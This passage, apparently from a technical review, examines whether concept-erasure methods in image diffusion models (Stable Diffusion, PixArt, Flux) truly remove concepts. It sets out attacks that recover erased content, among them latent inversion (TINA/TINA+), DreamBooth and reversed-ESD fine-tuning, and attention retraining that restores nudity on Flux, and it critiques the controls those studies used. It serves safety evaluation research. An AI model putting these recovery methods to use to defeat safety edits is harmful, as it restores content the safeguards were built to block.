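They obtained the latents by inverting each picture, using the erased model in the white-box test and the original model in the black-box test. In both tests, the erased model then generated a picture from each latent. The figures below are the shares of these generated pictures in which an object detector found the erased concept. For comparison, the detector found the concept in 96.1% of the original model's pictures.

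| Input to the erased model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the concept | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| White-box latent, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| White-box latent, concept named | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Black-box latent, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

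Receler shows the same pattern as STEREO. Adversarial prompts were no more effective against it than the concept's plain name, but when given white-box latents and an empty prompt, it generated the concept almost as often as the concept appeared in the unedited methods' reference pictures. Weng and colleagues did not test AdvUnlearn or STEREO, so their results support the general claim but can't be used to verify Xiang and colleagues' figures for those two models.

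The black-box test is close to the one proposed earlier, in which a researcher runs the edited model from latents known to produce the concept in the original. With an empty prompt, UCE scored 95.2%, almost the same as its white-box score and the 96.1% for the original pictures. This follows from the algebra, because UCE edits only W_K and W_V and barely changes the empty prompt's keys and values. Receler was trained against adversarial prompts, but with an empty prompt it still produced the concept in 79.0% of cases, from latents that nobody had adjusted for it.

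ESD's lower score of 57.3% is a doubtful measure of how much of the concept ESD removed, though it may indicate that training changed what the empty prompt produces. When Weng and colleagues inverted the pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model related to the one they had edited, the score rose to 89.9% for ESD and 90.5% for Receler, but fell to 78.1% for UCE. They suggest that latents from a different model fall outside the regions where erasure training suppressed the concept. That could explain the higher scores for ESD and Receler, but not the lower score for UCE.

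The edited model's response to the erased name may only partly explain why inversion fails when the prompt names the concept, because guidance makes any word with a strong effect pull the regenerated picture off its original path. For ESD, the name lowered the white-box score from 92.9% to 57.5%, and "object", a word that had not been erased, lowered it to 55.7%. For Receler, the score was 59.7% with the name and 56.9% with "object". For UCE, the score was 47.9% with "object" but 91.2% with the name, presumably because UCE had left the name with so little effect that it acted much like an empty prompt.

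These high scores came from standard inversion, which Xiang and colleagues found inadequate without text. The two findings may be compatible, because a detector can find a dog in a picture that has kept its layout but lost its fine detail, while recognising a tench or Van Gogh's brushwork depends on that detail.

Weng and colleagues also built IRECE, a defence that works on the latent. Partway through denoising, it uses cross-attention maps to find the region that matches the concept's name and replaces that region with fresh noise. With white-box latents and an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the score from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. It changes no weights, so a model can become more resistant to latent attacks, as to text attacks, without losing anything it has learned.

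### How much a chosen latent can contribute

The experiments show that a developer can greatly improve a model's resistance to text attacks while barely affecting its resistance to chosen latents. A low success rate for text attacks therefore doesn't establish that an edited model can no longer produce the concept. It is harder to say how much of the recovered picture comes from the model's own knowledge.

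A starting latent can hold far more information than a learned word embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent has 16,384 numbers and the embedding has 768. Pham and colleagues used the same embedding to generate many different pictures of a concept, while TINA finds a new latent for every target picture. Some of the gap between the two attacks may therefore come from the greater freedom of the latent search, and not from anything the text-robust method left in the denoiser.

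The self-consistency relation adds to this concern. If a latent satisfies it exactly at every step, DDIM sampling must lead back to the target picture, because each sampling step undoes one step of the inversion. This holds whether or not the network has learned the concept. Xiang and colleagues report that the original TINA could reconstruct pictures even with an untrained network, which is why they added the constraint in TINA+.

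Xiang and colleagues also looked for signs of the erased concepts inside the edited models. For each of four objects, they collected 50 latents found by inversion, ran them through the denoiser with an empty prompt, and plotted the activations from its middle layers. The latents themselves showed little grouping by object, but the activations formed four distinct clusters. They consider this consistent with the latents activating what remains of each concept.

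But each object had its own ESD model, so the clusters could also reflect differences between the four edited networks. Running the same random latents through all four models would test this. If those activations also formed four clusters, the plot would not be evidence that the models had kept the concepts.

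## Whether a regenerated image shows that the model kept the concept

Inverting a picture of a church produces a latent that may simply encode that picture. The edited model would then decode the latent without using any knowledge of churches, much as a photocopier can reproduce a picture of one. If so, the success of latent attacks is weak evidence about what erasure left in the denoiser.

### Regenerating a picture without knowing anything about it

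Suppose a denoiser outputs zero whatever latent it receives. It contains no information about pictures of any kind. The noise prediction drops out of the inversion rule, which becomes zₜ = aₜ·zₜ₋₁, and every step satisfies the self-consistency relation exactly. Since aₜ = √(αₜ/αₜ₋₁), most of the factors cancel over the whole inversion, and the starting latent is

z_T = √α_T·z₀

where T is the noisiest timestep. If α_T is 0.005, every number in the compressed picture shrinks to about 7% of its size. Sampling enlarges the numbers again by the same factors and returns the original picture. A classifier would count this as a successful recovery, though the network only changed the scale.

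A trained denoiser scrambles the picture more thoroughly, but the objection still applies. With small enough steps, deterministic sampling loses no information in either direction, so every picture has a starting latent, even a picture unlike anything in the training data. The existence of a latent that produces a church therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has kept the concept.

### Copies from an untrained network

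Xiang and colleagues tested the objection on an untrained U-Net with random weights. They inverted 50 pictures in Van Gogh's style and 50 of Taylor Swift, then had the same network regenerate them. The table shows the share of regenerated pictures that a classifier recognised and their average LPIPS distance from the originals, where lower means closer.

| Inversion method | Van Gogh recognised | Van Gogh LPIPS | Taylor Swift recognised | Taylor Swift LPIPS |
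|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inversion | 48% | 0.396 | 86% | 0.286 |
| TINA | 60% | 0.361 | 88% | 0.245 |
| TINA from a partly noisy latent | 28% | 0.482 | 60% | 0.484 |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0.651 | 0% | 0.749 |

The original TINA recovered Taylor Swift in 88% of attempts from a network with random weights, which had no knowledge of faces. It recovered Van Gogh's style in 60% of attempts from that network, but in only 44% from the STEREO model. If these rates measured retained knowledge, the STEREO model would have kept less of Van Gogh's style than the random network. TINA's original success rates therefore can't distinguish knowledge from copying.

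The white-box scores in *M-ErasureBench* are open to the same doubt, because Weng and colleagues used standard inversion without a check of this kind. Their black-box scores are more reliable because the original model produced the latents, so an edited model could reproduce the picture only if its own predictions stayed close to the original's. Receler's 79.0% in the black-box test is therefore better evidence of a surviving visual pathway than its 94.4% in the white-box test, although the black-box latents were still made from finished pictures.

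### How the energy constraint works

TINA+ uses the size of the latents to detect copying. Xiang and colleagues define a latent's energy as ‖zₜ‖², the sum of the squares of its D entries, where D is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The training mixture, zₜ = √αₜ·z₀ + √(1−αₜ)·n, shows how much energy to expect at each noise level. Squaring it gives

‖zₜ‖² = αₜ‖z₀‖² + 2√(αₜ(1−αₜ))·(z₀·n) + (1−αₜ)‖n‖²

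Each entry of the noise n is zero on average, so the middle term is also zero on average. The square of each entry averages 1, so ‖n‖² averages D. The expected energy is therefore

mₜ = αₜ‖z₀‖² + (1−αₜ)D

As the noise level rises, the picture's contribution shrinks and the total energy approaches D. The denoiser that always outputs zero gives a latent with energy αₜ‖z₀‖², which is the picture's contribution without the noise's. If the compressed picture has an energy of 12,000 and α_T is 0.005, the starting latent should have an energy of about 16,362, but this one has only 60.

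To judge how serious a shortfall is, Xiang and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the energy, the square root of

vₜ = 2(1−αₜ)²D + 4αₜ(1−αₜ)‖z₀‖²

In the example, this is about 181, so the latent falls 90 standard deviations short. The untrained U-Net behaved similarly. Its energy fell during inversion, when it should have risen.

TINA+ adds a penalty to the mismatch that it minimises at each step. The penalty is zero unless the latent's energy falls more than 10 standard deviations below the value expected for noise. With the denoiser that always outputs zero, no latent can meet both requirements, because self-consistency shrinks the latent while the penalty pushes its energy up towards that of noise. The search therefore ends at a compromise, which may not lead back to the picture.

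TINA+ also skips the start of the inversion, where the expected variation is so small that tiny numerical errors would look like large deviations. It starts instead from the picture with some random noise added. On the untrained network, this change alone left many false recoveries, as the third row of the table shows. When the penalty was also used, the classifier recognised none of the 100 pictures.

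There is little sign that the penalty achieves this by spoiling every inversion. On the original Stable Diffusion model, the energy stayed near its expected value and the penalty remained inactive. TINA+ also still recovered most concepts from edited models. However, the energy plots cover only the original model and the untrained network, so they don't show how closely inversions on edited models followed the expected energy.

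### What the constraint can't rule out

The expected energy depends on the noise level, the number of entries and the energy of the compressed picture, not on what the picture shows, so the test is the same for pictures of a church and a car with equal energy. The constraint excludes a network that can't turn pictures into anything like noise, but it wouldn't exclude a competent denoiser trained on everything except churches. That denoiser would have learned about stone walls, windows, towers and sky from pictures of other buildings, and could probably process a noisy picture of a church reasonably well.

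A latent with ordinary energy can also be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose that after an edit, the model generates a church only when one particular weighted sum of the latent's entries, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 4.75. In random noise, this happens about once in a million draws. Yet a latent at the threshold has only about 22 more units of energy than average, and the standard deviation of energy is 181, so it would pass the energy test as ordinary noise.

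A better control would compare two denoisers trained in the same way, except that one's training data contained no churches. If TINA+ regenerated churches only with the denoiser trained on them, its success on edited models would be strong evidence that those models had kept the concept. If it worked equally well with both, its success would show only that the edited models could still denoise images competently. Neither the original TINA paper nor its extended version reports such a test. Pham and colleagues ran an equivalent test for learned embeddings by leaving a handwritten digit out of a small model's training set, and the same pair of models could be used to test latents.

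Xiang and colleagues had a chance to run an easier version of this test. They wanted to repeat their tench experiment on PixArt-XL, a text-to-image model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, but switched to parachutes after finding that it "cannot generate" the fish. They could have inverted tench pictures on the unedited model to see whether it regenerated a fish that it couldn't draw on request. Even if it had, the result would have been ambiguous, because PixArt-XL might have learned what the fish looks like from pictures with other captions.

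### Whether the recovered latents resemble ordinary noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) asked whether latents that lead to erased concepts are as probable as those that lead to ordinary pictures. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Unlike TINA, their method gave the model each picture's caption during inversion. They defined memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether it comes from the training data or from generalisation. By that definition, a model that had never seen a church could still count as remembering one, so a positive result doesn't answer the objection about decoding.

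Their measure of probability is the negative log-likelihood of the starting latent under a standard normal distribution:

NLL(z) = (D/2)·log(2π) + ½‖z‖²

This score varies only with ‖z‖², so it carries the same information as the energy and would also miss a concept confined to a one-in-a-million set of latents. Random noise scores about 23,250. An all-zero latent has the lowest possible score but produces a poor picture, so a lower score isn't always better. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far the scores for concept pictures lie from those for random noise, and divide by the same distance for ordinary MS-COCO photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the concept's latents are about as close to noise as those of ordinary photographs. A thorough erasure should raise the ratio well above 1.

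The table also gives the share of regenerated churches that a classifier recognised, and their PSNR, a measure of how closely their pixels match the originals. A PSNR of 30 decibels means a typical error of about 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

| Model | Churches recognised | PSNR, churches | Ratio, churches | Ratio, nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 28.71 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| ESD | 96% | 28.76 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
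| AdvUnlearn | 96% | 28.71 | 2.02 | 1.39 |
| SalUn | 96% | 28.74 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| EraseDiff | 96% | 28.73 | 1.89 | 0.54 |
| Scissorhands | 96% | 28.71 | 2.17 | 0.80 |

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that none of the methods made the model forget, but the test may be unable to detect forgetting. For tench, the PSNR was 31.41 for the original model and all seven edited ones. The autoencoder probably sets that figure, because compression loses some detail whichever denoiser is used. If so, the inversions were close to their maximum accuracy on every model, and a slightly damaged denoiser could score about the same as an intact one.

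The ratio can also hide large changes. After EraseDiff erased nudity, the latents for nude pictures were about 5 times as far from random noise as with the original model. For ordinary photographs, the distance grew to about 14 times the original, so the ratio fell. The edited model still regenerated the nude pictures with a PSNR of 34 decibels. An edited model can therefore regenerate a picture accurately from a latent that is far from ordinary noise, as copying would predict.

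Rusanovsky and colleagues also found at least ten distinct latents for each of a few target pictures. They started from unrelated photographs, searched for different compressed versions that the decoder turned into the same target, and inverted each one. They suggest that this makes erasure harder, since there are many latents to block. But the variety comes from the autoencoder, which the erasure methods don't change, so it isn't evidence of many separate memories in the denoiser. Erasure may have raised the ratio in this experiment, which was 4.47 after ESD and 2.94 for the original model for churches, and 6.57 after ESD and 4.89 for the original model for Van Gogh's style. With only five target pictures per concept, the difference is only suggestive.

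In their most useful check, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches and shuffled them, producing an image that no model would have learned. They then inverted it on a model from which churches had been erased. The regenerated picture had a PSNR of 15 decibels and a latent score of 23,890, compared with about 26 decibels and 23,050 for the intact church. Inversion therefore works less well on a picture that fits the model badly, and the researchers use this result to answer the objection that inversion is too powerful to test memory.

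The answer is only partly convincing. The shuffled picture's latent has about 8% more energy than random noise, and TINA+ penalises only latents with too little energy, so it would not penalise this one. A church would also resemble the training images of a model trained on other buildings far more than shuffled patches would. When Rusanovsky and colleagues put the regenerated patches back in order, the result depended on the measure used. The CLIP similarity to "church" fell by only 10%, while a classifier's confidence fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001.

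### Activations inside the edited model

In the original TINA paper, Xiang and colleagues wrote that the four clusters of activations from their ESD models were a result that "confirms that the forbidden visual knowledge persists". In the extended paper, they say only that the result is consistent with the knowledge persisting.

The weaker claim is right, and the use of a separate edited model for each object is only one reason. The starting latents showed little grouping, but a plot of their 16,384 raw numbers can miss a faint trace of the target picture's layout. The plotted activations are averaged over all image positions, which reduces random variation and can reveal a small but consistent difference. Tench and churches differ in colour and shape, so a denoiser trained on neither might still respond to them differently. Running all 200 latents through one such denoiser would show how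 much of the clustering requires knowledge of the objects.

### Information from visible context and from fine-tuning

In the inpainting test, the picture around the hidden square supplies much of the concept, so what the model puts inside the square is better evidence than the overall score. Lu and colleagues report that the task-vector model, which had resisted textual inversion, filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Its CLIP score inside the square was 25.9, close to UCE's 26.9, while STEREO had the lowest score, 22.7. But the model could have continued the surrounding brushwork without knowing the style. A blank or unrelated fill is therefore clearer evidence that the concept is gone than a good fill is that it remains.

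Fine-tuning supplies still more information. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang used two methods to retrain models that had been edited with ESD and UCE. One was DreamBooth, which teaches a model a subject from a small set of pictures and links it to a rare word. The other reversed ESD's training, so that the concept's name pulled the picture towards the concept again. Either method brought back the cassette player in less than seven minutes on one graphics card. The table gives average classification accuracy over ten objects. The original model scored 74.9%.

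| Erasure method | After erasure | After DreamBooth | After reversed ESD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 58.3% | 48.8% |

Liu and Zhang argue that a concept was never truly removed if a small change to the weights can bring it back. But they don't define how small the change must be, and DreamBooth can also teach a model subjects it has never seen. After UCE erased chain saws, DreamBooth raised accuracy on them to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.3%. The example pictures must have added something the original model lacked, or at least made its chain saws easier to recognise. Liu and Zhang don't report a more informative test, which would compare how quickly a model relearns an erased object with how quickly it learns an unfamiliar one. If the erased object came back much faster, the model had probably kept some information about it.

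Their reversed training may supply a complete working version of the concept. Its target is

ε(z,t,u) + γ[ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t,∅)]

where c is a prompt such as "a photo of a church", u is a more general one such as "a photo of a building", and γ sets the strength. The notation suggests that the original model makes all three predictions, though Liu and Zhang later refer to signals "within the erased models". The algebra supports the first reading. After ESD, the edited model's own bracket points away from churches, so training towards it would not bring them back. If the original model did provide the target, the edited model was copying a teacher that still had the concept, and its fast recovery says little about what it had kept.

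### Why STEREO looks thorough in one study and fails in another

Shi and colleagues observe that tests of erasure differ in "the concept information they supply", and that their own test may build a concept partly from what it borrows from the original model. The table lists several tests, from those that supply the least information to those that supply the most, with STEREO's results. The 72.5% figure comes from Xiang and colleagues, and the rest come from Lu and colleagues.

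| What the researcher supplies | Objects recognised after STEREO |
|---|---|
| The concept's name | 0.0% |
| The name and extra random noise | 1.1% |
| An embedding learned from example pictures | 6.3% |
| The name and a latent from the original model's first 10 of 50 steps | 21.2% |
| A picture with its middle hidden | 63.8% |
| A latent computed from a complete picture | 72.5% |
| Example pictures and a change to the weights | Not tested |

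STEREO's score rises at every step. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Lu and colleagues averaged over ten objects and Xiang and colleagues over four, and much of the 63.8% comes from the visible part of the picture. Still, the trend explains the conflicting verdicts, because STEREO looks thorough when the edited model has to generate most of the church and fails when the researcher supplies nearly all of it.

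UCE reached 71.2% with an embedding of 768 numbers, while STEREO needed a latent calculated from a whole picture to reach about the same score. How much information it takes to bring a concept back is therefore a more useful measure than whether anything can bring it back at all. By this measure, STEREO removed, or at least made inaccessible, much more than UCE did.

The best evidence that STEREO left some visual knowledge in place is still the comparison with gradient ascent, which reached only 3.2% from the same kind of unfinished latent. However, gradient ascent may have caused too much damage for the denoiser to use the latent.

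The two TINA papers don't test gradient ascent or task vectors, so they offer no comparable figure. If TINA+ recovered churches from a gradient-ascent model about as often as from STEREO, its high scores would probably come from information in the latent. If it recovered almost no churches but still regenerated pictures of other subjects from the same model, the test could distinguish a denoiser that has lost the concept from one that has kept it.

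## Whether the argument holds when text and image share attention

All the erased models discussed so far take in text through separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, instead pass text and image tokens through the same attention operation, and the denoiser changes the text tokens from layer to layer. The proof that a text edit can leave the empty prompt's pictures unchanged needs restating for these models, because it relies on every layer receiving the same embeddings for the empty prompt.

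### How joint attention works

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) introduced the multimodal diffusion transformer, or MM-DiT, the architecture of Stable Diffusion 3. The denoiser cuts the latent into small patches and turns each patch into an image token, a list of numbers like a text token. In each block, text tokens X_txt have their own matrices for queries, keys and values:

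Q_txt = W_Q^txt·X_txt, K_txt = W_K^txt·X_txt, V_txt = W_V^txt·X_txt

Image tokens have a second set of projection weights, W_Q^img, W_K^img and W_V^img. The layer joins the text and image queries into one list Q, joins the keys and values in the same way into K and V, and computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V. According to *Generative Models*, it then splits the result back into text and image tokens, which go on to the next block.

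*Seg4Diff* (2025) lists four interactions when text and image share attention: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, self-attention handles the first and cross-attention the second. The other two let text tokens take in information from the picture and from one another inside the denoiser. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that the text tokens therefore contain information about the picture's current state. After one block, even the empty prompt's tokens can differ depending on whether the latent contains a half-formed church or a half-formed car.

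Text and image tokens also share one softmax, so blocking a text token increases the attention given to the remaining text and image tokens. Suppose an image position gives 40% of its attention to the token "church", 20% to other text and 40% to the rest of the picture. If an edit blocks "church", the softmax rescales the other two shares to 33% and 67%. The position now depends more on the picture, which may already contain part of a church. In a cross-attention layer, the same edit would shift attention only to other text tokens.

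Flux has 19 blocks of this kind, called dual-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks, in which text and image tokens pass through the same matrices. Its text token embeddings come from T5, a text encoder from Google. A CLIP encoder adds one summary vector for the whole prompt, which helps set the scale of activations throughout the denoiser.

Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 also predict a velocity instead of the noise. Their training mixture is zₜ = (1−t)·z₀ + t·n, where t runs from 0 to 1, and the velocity is n − z₀. Solving the mixture for z₀ and substituting gives

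n − z₀ = (n − zₜ)/(1−t)

The denoiser already has zₜ and t, so predicting the velocity amounts to predicting the noise. If v is the predicted velocity, then

v(z,t,c) − v(z,t,∅) = [ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t,∅)]/(1−t)

The difference between the two predictions is therefore still what the prompt adds, and the split between the image prior p(z) and the implicit classifier p(c|z) applies here too.

### Which parts of the argument survive

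The argument holds most easily for text-encoder edits, because they still leave the denoiser's weights unchanged. Methods that intervene only while the model runs also leave those weights unchanged. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026), for example, erases celebrities, styles and nudity from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux with a steering vector and no fine-tuning.

An edit to the text-side matrices can still spare the empty prompt, but the condition is stricter. Let D be the change to one of these matrices. The edit must satisfy

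D·x = 0

for every text token x that the empty prompt produces in that block, whatever the latent and timestep. If this holds in every block, the earlier layer-by-layer reasoning applies and the edited model makes the same empty-prompt predictions as the original.

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, x can only be one of the empty prompt's 77 embeddings. These span at most 77 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves at least 691 in which an edit can act on the concept's name. In a joint-attention model, x varies with the latent and the timestep, and its possible values may span every dimension. If they do, only D = 0, meaning no edit at all, would meet the condition exactly. A developer could come close to meeting it by collecting text tokens from many empty-prompt runs and penalising changes to their outputs. Small errors could still add up over blocks and denoising steps, so the developer would have to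 measure whether the edit had preserved the image prior.

An edit that acts only at the positions of the concept's tokens avoids this difficulty. An empty prompt contains none of those tokens, so the edit has no effect and the model generates the same images as before.

Edits to the shared matrices in Flux's single-stream blocks have no comparable guarantee. Training such a matrix on a text token also changes its output for any image token that isn't orthogonal to the text token, so an edit aimed at a word can change how the denoiser processes the picture, whatever the prompt. ESD-u's training on a concept's name can carry over to the empty prompt in the same way. The change might remove the concept from the image prior, or it might damage unrelated pictures and leave the concept recoverable. Single-stream blocks make up two-thirds of Flux's blocks, so we can't work out from algebra alone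 what a text-keyed edit to the whole model leaves behind.

### Where erasure acts in Flux

Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, examined erased versions of Flux.1 [dev], an openly released model. They found that Flux links words to regions of the picture even though it has no cross-attention layers. In the original model, the token "soccer" has a clear region of influence in the attention map, which fades after erasure. They conclude that every existing erasure method for Flux works by suppressing attention to the concept's tokens.

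The evidence for "every" method is limited. The supplement to the conference version, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2026), shows attention maps for four methods and a single prompt. One of the four, EAP, didn't reduce the overall rate of nudity, so weaker attention in one example doesn't necessarily mean that the erasure works.

The finding also depends partly on how the researchers set up the erasure. They found training the value matrices in Flux unstable, so they adapted ESD and Ablating Concepts, an early fine-tuning method, to train queries and keys instead. Queries and keys determine how much attention each token receives, so edits to them appear as changes in attention. EraseAnything, the first erasure method designed for Flux, includes a training term for the attention maps, according to *Uni-AdaVD* (2026).

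*Uni-AdaVD* also reports that swapping the values for "cat" and "dog" in Flux changed which animal appeared, while swapping the keys had little effect. The values therefore seem to carry more of the concept's identity. *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) similarly describes keys as controlling where attention goes and values as controlling what it delivers. An edit confined to queries and keys would leave the value matrices unchanged, so the model would keep much of what it needs to turn the word into a picture.

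### What the recovered pictures imply

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the erased concepts could return. Their attack prompts the model for the concept and retrains some of the text-side query and key weights. It doesn't search for a latent, so it doesn't directly test the visual pathway.

The table shows how often a detector found nudity in pictures generated from 109 I2P prompts. ConceptPrune removes selected neurons, and EAP adds a form of adversarial training meant to protect other concepts. The two ESD models differ in erasure strength.

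| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original Flux.1 [dev] | 44.0% | 100% |
| EAP | 44.0% | 99.1% |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.1% | 87.2% |
| MACE | 30.3% | 85.3% |
| EraseAnything | 29.4% | 89.0% |
| ESD, strength 1 | 21.1% | 86.2% |
| ESD, strength 3 | 14.7% | 89.9% |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1% | 72.5% |

Several of these methods had barely erased nudity to begin with. *EraseAnything++* (2026) attributes such "concept residue" to Flux's architecture, which lacks the cross-attention layers that ESD, UCE and MACE target. Jiang and colleagues left UCE out because it badly distorted Flux's pictures, so there is no result here for the method that comes closest to the proof's condition in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

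The attack also more than doubled the rate of nudity in the original model, where nothing had been erased, so the increase in the erased models isn't purely a recovery of lost ability. The erased models all stayed below 100%, with ConceptPrune 27.5 percentage points short, which suggests that some of the edits still had an effect. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a positive result from the detector doesn't always mean exposed body parts, and that badly degraded pictures from UnlearnDiffAtk often counted as successes.

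Even so, the results are evidence that much of the ability remained. The attack changes only how text tokens take part in attention in the dual-stream blocks. It does not alter the value matrices, the image-side weights or any of the 38 single-stream blocks, and those parts could still produce the pictures. Jiang and colleagues describe current erasure as a "fragile suppression of localized attention signals", which fits this result for nudity.

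It is less clear how much the attack itself contributes. It retrains 3.57 megabytes of weights, which is a small part of Flux. But that is roughly one to two million numbers, compared with 768 in an embedding learned for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The formulas define the training target using "the original parameters", which could mean the model before erasure. If so, the attack copies from a model that still has the concept, which is also the weakness of Liu and Zhang's reversed training. Jiang and colleagues report no control on a model that never learned the concept.

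The results for artistic style are much weaker. After the attack, a classifier ranked Van Gogh first in 20% of pictures for Ablating Concepts, 10% for EraseAnything and 4% for ESD. For Picasso, the figures were 68%, 14% and 30%. The style table has no scores for the original Flux, so a low figure could mean that the style is gone, that the attack failed, or that the classifier seldom recognized the style even in the original model's pictures.

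Text attacks designed for earlier models are even less informative about Flux. Ring-A-Bell, for example, adds a direction for the concept to the prompt's embedding. When Jiang and colleagues computed such a direction for nudity, the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary included "nude" and "naked", while in T5's they included "matter" and "taking". On the original Flux, Ring-A-Bell lowered the nudity rate from 44.0% to 40.4%. Its failure on an erased Flux model may therefore come from the change of text encoder rather than the erasure.

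### The latent test on a transformer

Xiang and colleagues used chosen latents on a newer architecture, the transformer PixArt-XL-2-512x512. No erased version was publicly available, so they erased parachutes themselves with ESD. In the appendix to the original TINA paper, they show recovered parachutes and say the pictures confirm the attack's "broad generalizability", but they give no success rate.

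In the extended paper, Xiang and colleagues report that the erased model produced no recognised parachutes from ordinary prompts, while TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 target pictures, or 84%. They found the same rate for parachutes after ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so replacing the U-Net with this transformer made no visible difference.

PixArt doesn't use joint attention, however. Xiang and colleagues tested a version of PixArt-α, which applies self-attention to image tokens and then cross-attention to fixed text embeddings (*DiT-Air*, 2025). In the equations in *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), the keys and values come from the text and the queries from the image features. The original proof therefore applies to this model without change, and the experiment can't show what happens when the denoiser updates the text tokens.

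The test also covers only one concept and one erasure method, and the paper doesn't specify which ESD variant it used. It also doesn't repeat on PixArt the untrained-network check that exposed the false recoveries on the U-Net. The 84% is open to the same doubts as the other TINA+ scores.

### How far the tests cover current generators

By 2026, research on image generation had largely moved to joint attention. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes MM-DiT as the architecture that modern generators use instead of the U-Net. *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance* describes modern image-editing models the same way; these typically have 60 dual-stream blocks.

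Jiang and colleagues tested joint-attention models but not the visual pathway. Most of their figures come from Flux.1 [dev], with some results from its sibling Flux.1 [schnell] and example pictures from Stable Diffusion 3. The TINA papers test the visual pathway, but only in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and PixArt. Neither group gave an erased joint-attention model an empty prompt and compared its pictures with the original model's from the same starting latents. That comparison would not require an attack, but researchers would first have to check that the original model produces usable pictures from an empty prompt.

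Some newer models also let users supply visual information directly. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that FLUX.1 Kontext accepts a reference picture and processes its tokens in the same attention layers as the text and the output image. A user could upload a picture of an erased concept and ask for a different background without naming the concept. An edit that only suppresses attention to the concept's name would then do nothing, and the model could copy much of what it needed from the picture.
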